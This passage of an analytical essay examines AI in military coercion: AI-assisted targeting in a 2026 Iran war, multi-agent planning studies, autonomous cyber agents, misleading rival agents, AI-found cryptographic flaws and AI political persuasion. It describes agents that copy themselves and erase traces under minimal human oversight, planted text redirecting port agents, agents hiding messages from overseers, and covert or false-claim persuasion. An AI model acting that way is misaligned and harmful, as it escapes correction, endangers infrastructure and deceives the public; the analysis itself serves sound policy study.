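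People can also remain in the loop without contributing much. Lacey cites reports that early in the Gaza war, Israel's Lavender system identified targets so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide whether to attack.

### Staffs and teams of agents under test

Two exercises from July 2025 provide some evidence about how officers use AI when they plan. Aaron Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf of the US Army War College describe them in *AI Command and Staff* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). Both exercises used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

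In one exercise, a team on a staff course played a game set in the Pacific and asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the rules allowed. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players built on it and took thirty minutes to realise that it would not work. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. In the other exercise, student strategists worked out a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposals left out Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor Donovan's answers mentioned.

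Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal and give no measured comparison with teams that worked without AI. The exercises used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Wilcox and Metcalf also conclude more broadly that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, as the scholars Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen had argued before them, but that conclusion is less secure than it was. The players' deference to the machine is harder to dismiss, because even if a better model made fewer mistakes, officers who had seen it succeed many times might be even slower to notice one.

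The proposals for agentic warfare also assume that many agents working together will outperform one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 260 configurations, giving single agents and four kinds of team the same tools, instructions and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator beat the single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. But every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than the single agent on a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones.

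Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent has the full history of the task, while the members of a team must compress their information into messages and lose detail. Teams whose members worked independently also amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work.

Larger teams of agents can lose more performance when information is divided among them. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), pairs of agents that each held part of the information performed 15 to 49% worse than one agent that held all of it. With 50 agents, the loss on the harder tasks was 80 to 100%. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 runs with up to 256 agents, found no improvement beyond 64 agents. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team only matched a single agent, even with two to three times the computing power.

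Teams of agents do well when the work consists of several separate searches. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which a lead agent with several subordinates outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on research tasks. The benefit was greatest on questions that agents could explore in several directions at once.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles a joint military headquarters. Each agent served a different person, and all the agents shared one limited resource, much as an army and an air force might compete for the same transport aircraft. The study covered five recent models and 77 scenarios. In one setting, agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while one agent acting for everybody achieved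 64%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

Much of this can be fixed. Appointing a team leader improved the results at every team size. In a separate test, where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single coordinator. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of 11 models on 32 tasks, also found that better instructions recovered part of the loss.

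These studies suggest that large teams of agents will speed up observation more than planning. Hundreds of agents can search satellite images or look for flaws in software at the same time. In a campaign plan, however, the landing depends on the air cover and the air cover on the fuel, so the work needs a single planner or a firmly led team. Military staffs already use the remedies that worked, a leader and clear procedures. The tests were civilian, and no enemy jammed the agents' messages or planted false ones, so the results probably overstate how well teams would coordinate in a war.

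### The war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran, which American and Israeli forces began on 28 February, is the largest test so far of AI-assisted targeting. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, explains in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that Maven combined intelligence from many sources to find and rank targets, with Claude as an additional layer of reasoning. According to The Decoder, the system also supplied coordinates, recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for strikes.

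American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all the American strikes. Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University cited in Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, points out that the United States carried out about 2,000 strikes in four days, while the coalition against Islamic State needed six months to carry out that many in Iraq and Syria. AI does not explain all of this difference, since the pace of an air campaign also depends on how many aircraft and munitions a country commits and what it is trying to hit.

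One of the clearest gains was defensive. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and it remains unclear how much AI contributed.

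Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than forty days. The United States has not obtained a political settlement. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the memorandum soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, and talks in September did not end the dispute (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets.

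On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* (2026). The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and President Trump said he no longer needed a deal.

Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The record so far supports him. Strikes on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That is about as directly as a state can attack an opponent's decision-making, but the government that replaced him has kept refusing American terms. By December, each side was trying to coerce the other by stopping its shipping, which works slowly.

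One war cannot prove that speed never wins concessions. A slower campaign might have achieved even less, and the Americans used AI mainly to find targets. There is little sign that they tried to overload Iranian officials with decisions. But the United States had a very large advantage in speed, and if such an advantage were decisive at every level of warfare, as Jensen and colleagues predicted, it should have had more political effect.

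### Data and judgement in war

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) had already given a reason to doubt that automation would produce quick victories. He argues that AI automates prediction, which means filling in missing information from information already stored. As prediction becomes easier, the data it draws on becomes more valuable, and so does judgement about what to predict and what to do with the answer. A forecasting system can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

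Companies get good data and clear judgement from stable institutions, such as technical standards, enforceable contracts and agreed goals. War tends to break out where shared institutions are weak. Enemies hide and falsify data, each war differs from the last, and even people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

Lindsay considers whether war meets eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks suited to machine learning. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of examples, clear goals, no long chains of reasoning, and a task that does not change quickly. He thinks war easily meets only one, tolerance for error, and even that varies, since a hostage rescue allows very little. If AI speeds up war, the task also changes faster, which makes one of the conditions AI needs harder to meet.

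He therefore expected automation to succeed mainly in the most bureaucratic parts of military work, such as logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. He also thought that armies using it would depend on people more than before, because opponents would corrupt its data, move the conflict to places and targets it had not been trained for, or prolong the war.

Part of this argument is out of date. Lindsay treated long chains of reasoning as an obstacle and artificial general intelligence as science fiction. Since then, agents have carried out most of a large cyber campaign and, in OpenAI's test, broken into Hugging Face. Both tasks required many steps that depended on one another. Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together also produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Few people in 2023 would have expected a prediction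 machine to do such work.

The institutional part of Lindsay's theory has held up better. Lindsay suggested that AI might have some potential in conflicts within shared systems, where spies and saboteurs already operate. The break-ins fit this theory, since computer networks run on shared protocols and give clear feedback. A password, for example, either works or fails. The targeting campaign in Iran also fits, because targeting is one of the most procedural activities in war, with standard files, ranked lists and legal reviews.

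The failures also occurred where Lindsay had expected difficulty, in data and judgment. Outdated data reportedly contributed to the strike on Minab. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 had the technical skill to attack a real software project but misjudged whether the project was a legitimate target. Iran responded to an air force it could not match by attacking merchant shipping and prolonging the war, as Lindsay would have predicted, although a weaker state might do the same against any superior air force, whether or not that force used AI.

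His theory is now most useful for estimating which tasks agents will speed up. Agents should be quick to find a flaw in a port's cargo software, but they will be much less help to a cabinet that cannot agree on what it wants from the country that owns the port.

### Paralysing an opponent or coercing it

The staff with 100 overdue decisions is nearly paralyzed. It cannot move its reserves in time to stop an attack, so overloading it is closer to brute force than to coercion. The Chinese doctrine that Jensen and Strohmeyer describe, which includes attacks on decision networks, has the same purpose.

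Coercion works only if the opponent can still make decisions. Someone has to consider the demand, persuade colleagues to concede and send orders that subordinates will obey. An attacker that overloads the whole government therefore delays any answer to its own ultimatum. If a cabinet needs three days to agree on a concession and the attacker's agents raise the demand every three hours, the demand will have changed before the cabinet can accept it.

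Speed could still deter, as Scale AI hopes, if the opponent believed that any attack would meet a prepared response. But the opponent has to know about the advantage beforehand, and a staff's speed is harder to display than a fleet. A convincing demonstration might also show the opponent what the agents look for and how to mislead them. Lindsay adds that a state fighting with machines risks few of its own people, and so reveals little about how much it is willing to suffer. An opponent may prolong the war or attack civilians to find out.

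An attacker might try to paralyse the army's staff while leaving the cabinet free to deliberate. This would be difficult, because the cabinet depends on the same staff for news of the war. Ministers who receive late or false reports may not realise that they are losing, and would then have no reason to concede.

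## Holding machine networks at risk

A state that wants a rival's cabinet to remain able to concede has to put pressure on something other than the cabinet. One option is to threaten the infrastructure that ordinary life depends on, such as the grid, ports, banks and waterworks. In military language, a state holds a target at risk when it could damage the target at a time of its choosing. A state can do this from a distance with missiles. It could also do it with access to a rival's computers, and AI agents could make that access much easier to get.

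### What goes in, what comes out and where it breaks

Breaking into protected networks takes labour, computing power and knowledge of weaknesses, and skilled labour used to be the scarcest. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) wrote that skill is the weapon in cyber warfare, and that attacking good defences had become so expensive that only states and comparable actors could afford it. They thought a single agent able to replace a skilled human was probably a decade or more away. The break-ins of 2025 and 2026 make that estimate look far too cautious.

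Agents replace some of that labour with computing power, which a state can buy in bulk, and can also produce the knowledge. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found thousands of unfixed flaws in common software, according to The Star's *Latest Anthropic AI model finds cracks in software defences* (2026).

Hacking a network gives a state access, meaning it can get into the system and do things there. A state can keep its access for spying or a future crisis, use it to cause damage, or reveal it to frighten the owner. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had stayed inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Using or revealing access tends to end it, because the owner starts looking for the intruder.

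Defenders can disrupt an intruder's access by detecting the intruder, repairing the flaw it came through, or isolating the affected machines. They can also run the equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers who had broken into three power companies cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers manually and restored the supply within about six hours.

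### Military AI cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, described fully autonomous agents that a state might build to plan and carry out whole cyber operations. Using a standard seven-stage model of an attack, from scouting the target to doing the final damage, they found existing tools or prototypes for every stage but the last. Deciding what to do once inside the target was still the least developed part in mid-2025. They concluded that the remaining work was mostly integration, although they knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent.

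They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilian life is a strong means of coercion. A state might also want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government or cuts it off. This would appeal most to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

Dubber and Lazar put the most stress on the danger of copying. A drone that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel, but an agent could leave copies of itself on many machines, or run in pieces across them, and survive the loss of any one. They concede that running a large model in pieces would be slow and harder to hide, but they regard this as an engineering problem that a well-resourced state could solve within a few years.

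Dubber and Lazar also answer three possible objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too brittle. They reply that computer networks follow fixed protocols and are easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without being able to adapt. The second is that the traffic from copying large models would reveal the agents. They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without prompt detection. The third is that a ban would help. They doubt this because code spreads easily and states could not inspect one another's cyber weapons without spoiling them.

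All this supports their warning about catastrophe better than the idea that such agents would coerce well. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files, and the worm spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Russian ones. An agent that nobody can eradicate has a similar defect, since its owner may be unable to call it off. The dead hand has a different problem, because it deters only rivals that know about it, and they will start searching for it.

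### The US Army's plans

The US Army wants agents with some of these features. Army Cyber Command has a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE to build agents that navigate an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets there. Sam Biddle reported this in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026), using documents the Army had circulated to possible contractors.

Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the programme is mainly for offensive missions and calls for "minimal human oversight". Neutralizing a target can mean deleting or disabling it, permanently or temporarily. The agents are meant to copy themselves onto other devices, report back as little as possible, and erase themselves when they finish, ideally before the victim notices. Operators could set triggers beforehand that determine what the agents attack and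 where. The Army asked companies for proposals in July 2026, and it is not publicly known whether a working tool exists.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs the security company Abundant, asked whether an agent would take down an American water utility on the way to its target if the adversary had staged its operation there. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes his remark from Biddle's report. William Marcellino of RAND said that armies can trust a 19-year-old corporal with live rounds because he knows enough about the world to sense what he shouldn't do, and that public AI systems lack this knowledge. The attack on a bystander in AISI's July test supports both points.

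The Army is currently more cautious in practice than in its plans. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said on 12 October that a human was still in the loop for all of its agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He intends to loosen the limits gradually as the agents prove reliable.

As specified, ECHOTRIBBLE suits sabotage better than coercion, because an agent that erases itself before anyone sees it leaves the attacker with nothing to threaten. A coercer would be more interested in the option to disable a target temporarily, since the victim could then get its equipment back by complying.

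### How much each side gains from automation

Measurements of how well AI agents can attack networks go out of date within months. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024, researchers found GPT-4 agents could exploit 87% of a set of known flaws when given descriptions of them, but did poorly on flaws nobody had described. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* describes a 2025 evaluation in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only 16% of 50 challenges drawn from real attacks. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity and planned to limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). These tests use different scales, so they cannot yield a rate of improvement,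 but the agents are clearly improving.

Figures for defence are scarcer. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said its AI monitoring platform detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. At that rate, it would miss about 100 of every 1,000 intrusions. If intruders had to get past three such systems that failed independently, only one in 1,000 would succeed (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Layers of defence therefore help a great deal, but an attacker whose agents can easily make 10,000 attempts would still expect ten successes. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, because too many can make defenders miss real ones.

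In experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Oesch and colleagues trained attacking and defending agents in turn. Each side learned to cope with the other's latest version, so neither kept its lead. In real organisations, attackers and defenders are less evenly matched. Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point point out that one person can set up an automated attack with little infrastructure, while automated defence requires testing, integration and coordination across an organisation. They add that defending agents trained by trial and error choose countermeasures quickly but struggle on unfamiliar networks.

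In an August letter, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They added that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *Cyber chief* that AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure would come within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses open.

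Automation probably favours the attacker most where the defender is poor. A large bank can use the newest models to find flaws in its own code, then fix them. A small town's waterworks may have one technician and a controller that the manufacturer no longer supports. A coercer would find plenty of targets like the waterworks, but might have to threaten many of them to worry a national government.

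### Misleading a rival's agents

If a rival uses agents to run its ports or defend its networks, an attacker can also target those agents. Agents have to read emails, web pages, system logs and one another's messages, and they can mistake planted text for facts or instructions. Suppose a port's agent reads a forged notice that a berth has closed and tells the scheduling agent. The scheduling agent diverts two ships and the trucking agent then cancels the lorries, each acting sensibly on the message it received.

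The attacker's agents have the same weakness. Oesch and colleagues cite an experiment in which defenders recognised that an intruder was an AI agent and altered their system's responses to make the agent fail. The US Army is planning decoys that would lure hostile agents away from its most valuable systems and use up their computing budget. Dubber and Lazar propose similar traps, along with corrupted data that would make an intruding agent behave erratically.

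Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, explains why protecting each agent separately is not enough. Agents often communicate in free-form language, which is harder to police than a fixed list of commands. False data, leaked secrets and instructions that defeat an agent's safeguards can pass from one agent to the next. Agents can also coordinate through messages hidden in innocent-looking text, so that an overseer who checks each message sees nothing wrong. Schroeder de Witt is mapping a new field, so he describes possible failures more than he measures their frequency.

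How far an error spreads depends on how many other agents each affected agent misleads. If each misleads two, a single error reaches 1,024 new agents in the tenth round (2^10). If checks between agents reduce the average to one half, the error misleads an average of only one further agent in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1). Modest checks, such as having a person confirm unusual orders, can therefore help a defender a lot, though they also reduce some of the speed it wanted from agents.

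Corrupted agents make an awkward threat, because once the attacker announces what it has done, the rival can switch them off and return to human staff. The attacker's leverage comes from the rival's dependence on the agents. A port that dismissed its human schedulers years ago may have to close if it switches its agents off, while one that kept its schedulers would lose some efficiency for a few weeks.

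### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent case shows what can happen when someone finds a weakness that many countries share. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and have not published the methods or the exact dates of discovery.

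Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, which he declined to name. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

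For a time, a few researchers, the American government and at least one ally had knowledge that might have given them access to systems around the world. No public evidence suggests that Washington tried to threaten anyone with it. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) instead urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say these methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Rivals could read the advice too, and the new standards are public.

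Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous findings. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November it published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, but the attack was theoretical and posed no practical danger. The weaknesses announced in December are unrelated to that work.

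Defenders moved at very different speeds. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration to quantum-resistant encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US government had moved its deadline from 2035 to 2030 earlier in the year. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

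Many users had a head start because of earlier worries about quantum computers. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that post-quantum encryption already covered most human-generated traffic with its network. Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic at about 70%. Equipment is a harder problem. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that some devices check their own software with a mechanism built into the hardware, which may be impossible to update after purchase. Owners would have to replace any devices they couldn't update.

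The two companies found the weaknesses independently, so a state that kept such knowledge secret could not assume that it would stay the only one to have it. The companies themselves noted that American labs are not the only research labs. A state that kept quiet to threaten others would also leave its own banks and ministries exposed.

### Why access makes an awkward threat

A coercer has to convince its target that it can do harm. A state can parade a missile through its capital and still have the missile afterwards, but the most convincing evidence of access to a target's computers also reveals what the target needs to fix. Oesch and colleagues write that cyber weapons "only work well once", or until defenders learn of the flaw and repair it.

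Suppose a state has access to a rival's grid. If it just says so, the rival may think it is bluffing. If it proves the claim by handing over internal documents, the rival knows which network to search. The best compromise may be to show the effect but hide how it got in, for example by blacking out one district for ten minutes. But that alerts the engineers, who may disconnect the control system or send crews to the substations. If the state had entered ten substations through the same flaw, it could lose access to all of them after a demonstration at one.

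Even a vague warning can prompt repairs. The December announcements named no algorithm, but they came with calls for whole industries to upgrade. Warnings do not always make defenders move faster, though. The NCSC kept its timetable unchanged, and a coercer might hope that other defenders would do the same.

Some access survives exposure because the target cannot close it quickly. Examples include equipment whose software cannot be changed and data that has already been stolen. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. New encryption cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. A state that could read a minister's old correspondence could prove it by quoting a line, without losing access to the rest.

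### The record of cyber coercion

The best-known count of results is in *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. They examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. By their coding, about 6% were followed by a concession, meaning an observable change in the target's behaviour that served the attacker's aims. Jensen later helped to run the Red Kraken exercise and to argue for agentic warfare.

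That is far below the roughly 35% that Downes found for compellence in general, but Downes's figure covers attempts to compel, while the cyber dataset includes many espionage operations in which the attacker wanted information and demanded nothing. If, for illustration, only a third of the operations carried a demand and these produced all the concessions, their success rate would be about 17%.

Counting only visible concessions as successes can understate how often cyber coercion works, because it misses governments that gave way quietly and threats so effective that the attacker never had to act. It may also overstate success by attributing to a cyber operation a concession that sanctions or troops produced. The data end more than a decade ago, well before AI agents could do any of this work. They still give a reason to start from a low estimate of how often cyber coercion works, because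 the states in the dataset included the world's most capable attackers and rarely got a visible concession.

### Whether agents could replace lost access

Agents might solve the problem of exposure by finding new ways in as fast as the target closes the old ones. Oesch and colleagues consider a future in which agents devise new attacks in hours or even minutes, and doubt that defenders could always keep up. A coercer would then not need to protect any single route. It could cut a city's power, wait for the repair, and cut it again by another route, until the target had good reason to expect more attacks.

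Suppose an attacker gains access to ten new systems a week, and the defender finds and closes a fifth of the attacker's total each week. The total settles at 50, where the defender closes ten a week, as many as the attacker gains. If a demonstration then alarms the defender and it begins to close three-fifths a week, the total falls to about 17. To get back to 50, the attacker's agents would have to break into 30 new systems a week, three times as many as before.

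They might manage it. Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. The cryptography case also suggests that finding flaws is becoming faster than fixing them. Researchers found the weaknesses in months of testing, and some of the repairs will take years.

But the calculation treats all access as equal, even though fifty routes into company payrolls are worth less to an attacker than one route into the grid. Defenders can also use agents to search the same software for flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos's capabilities, it withheld the model from the public and formed an alliance with security specialists to strengthen defences, which gave defenders a head start on attackers without comparable models. Isolating systems or operating them manually can also block many routes at once, including ones the attacker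 has not yet found. Dubber and Lazar recommend both measures, but observe that existing infrastructure often lacks them because of their cost or because owners trust their outer defences.

The threat would therefore last longest against systems that the owner can neither repair nor disconnect during a crisis. Even with those systems, regaining access might not be enough to force a concession. Human hackers struck Ukraine's grid again in December 2016, a year after the first blackout, and cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. Ukraine made no known concession after either attack. Agents might shorten the interval between attacks from a year to a day, but a government could still prefer a week of short blackouts to giving up a province.

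## Influencing and recruiting people

A blackout puts pressure on a government only through the people who suffer it. A state could also use AI agents to approach people directly. It could try to persuade much of the public, deceive or frighten the few officials who make a decision, or recruit individuals to act for it inside the rival country. Each approach starts with finding the right people and, if it succeeds, ends with the government making a different decision. Most of the evidence covers only one or two of the steps in between.

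### Acting on an opponent's will

In 2019, before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, Michael Mazarr and colleagues at RAND described "virtual societal warfare", in which an attacker would manipulate or disrupt the information that a society's economy and institutions depend on, using anything from fabricated video to altered databases. For example, bank customers might find their balances wrong, then see a fake video of the bank's director explaining why. People would no longer know which records and institutions to trust. Zweibelson's phantasmal war is a more extreme version of the same idea.

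Writers in China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have been interested in acting directly on an opponent's will. They call war organised around AI "intelligentized warfare", and include in it action against an enemy's thinking. The general and biologist He Fuchu predicted in the 2010s that fighting would spread from the physical world and information networks into human consciousness. In January 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University asked in the military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, whether an enemy's will to fight could be changed without bloodshed. They thought an AI with human-level abilities might use language to form close relationships with people, alter what they perceive as real, and shape public opinion before a conflict began. They presented this partly as a danger, and concluded that war would still mean compelling an enemy to submit.

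*How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi, 2026) concludes that the most ambitious Chinese concepts for influencing people, which involve intimidating elites and directly manipulating senior decision-makers, "remain largely theoretical". The paper analyses essays on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the essays' discussion of AI concerned practical uses such as decision support and unmanned weapons, and their discussion of influencing minds was mainly about mass persuasion. This suggests that Chinese officers have no agreed method for making a rival's leaders give in, although newspaper essays are a poor guide to secret programmes.

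### AI against expert persuaders

To change a country's policy through persuasion, an agent has to reach people, hold their attention and change their minds. The change has to last until it matters and affect what people do, and enough people have to change for the government to respond. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI can change minds, and it clearly can.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics,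 had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It replied almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A state whose agents lied would therefore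 probably lose little persuasive power, at least until someone corrected them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's persuasive effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An earlier paper from the same line of research, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. An attacker would therefore need to repeat the conversations or hold them shortly before a vote.

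An attacker would also need people to act on their new opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues showed that AI conversations can increase political activity such as signing petitions. But the conversations that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that get people to act, so the attacker could be badly wrong if it judged its progress by opinion polls.

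### Covert persuasion

A foreign state would often want to hide its attempts to influence people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

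Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Open persuasion in a single conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because users do not have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

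The comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, so its users probably heard much less argument than people in a conversation devoted to it. Other experiments suggest that openness can reduce persuasion, depending on how much people learn. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling participants an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants saw both the chatbot's purpose and its instructions before they talked to it, and persuasion fell on all 60 British policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A state that hid its chatbot's instructions would avoid this loss, but would still have to get people to talk about its subject.

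### From a changed mind to a changed policy

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, after talking to a chatbot, roughly one in ten opposition supporters in Canada and Poland and about one in 25 in the United States said they would switch their vote. David Rand, a senior author on the studies, warned that people may not vote the way they say they will.

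The participants had agreed to take part, but most voters have not. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates receiving a message from accepting it. Even a convincing argument has no effect on people who delete it unread. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent more than 3 million campaign texts and got about 35,000 AI conversations, or about one for every 86 texts.

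At these rates, texting every registered voter once would not have reversed Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so about 635,000 Leave voters would have had to switch sides to change the result. An attacker who texted all 46.5 million registered voters and got the American firm's response rate would have had about 540,000 conversations. If 21 in 100 of those people had switched sides, about 113,000 votes would have moved, less than a fifth of the number needed.

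A hidden bias in a chatbot that everybody already used could do more, even with a much smaller effect on each person. A 1-point shift among the 33.6 million people who voted would have moved 336,000 votes. That would still not have changed the result, and the attacker would have had to control the chatbot for weeks without anyone noticing. But a shift of that size might decide a closer vote, so the small effect Velez and colleagues found is only partly reassuring.

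A referendum is also the easiest case for the attacker, because the vote settles the question. If a foreign state wants a government to withdraw troops or drop a territorial claim, a temporary change in public opinion does not oblige that government to act. The government can wait for opinion to recover, make its case with its own AI, or ignore the public until the next election. Ministers must also consider allies, generals and their own parties, whom the attacker's chatbots may never have reached.

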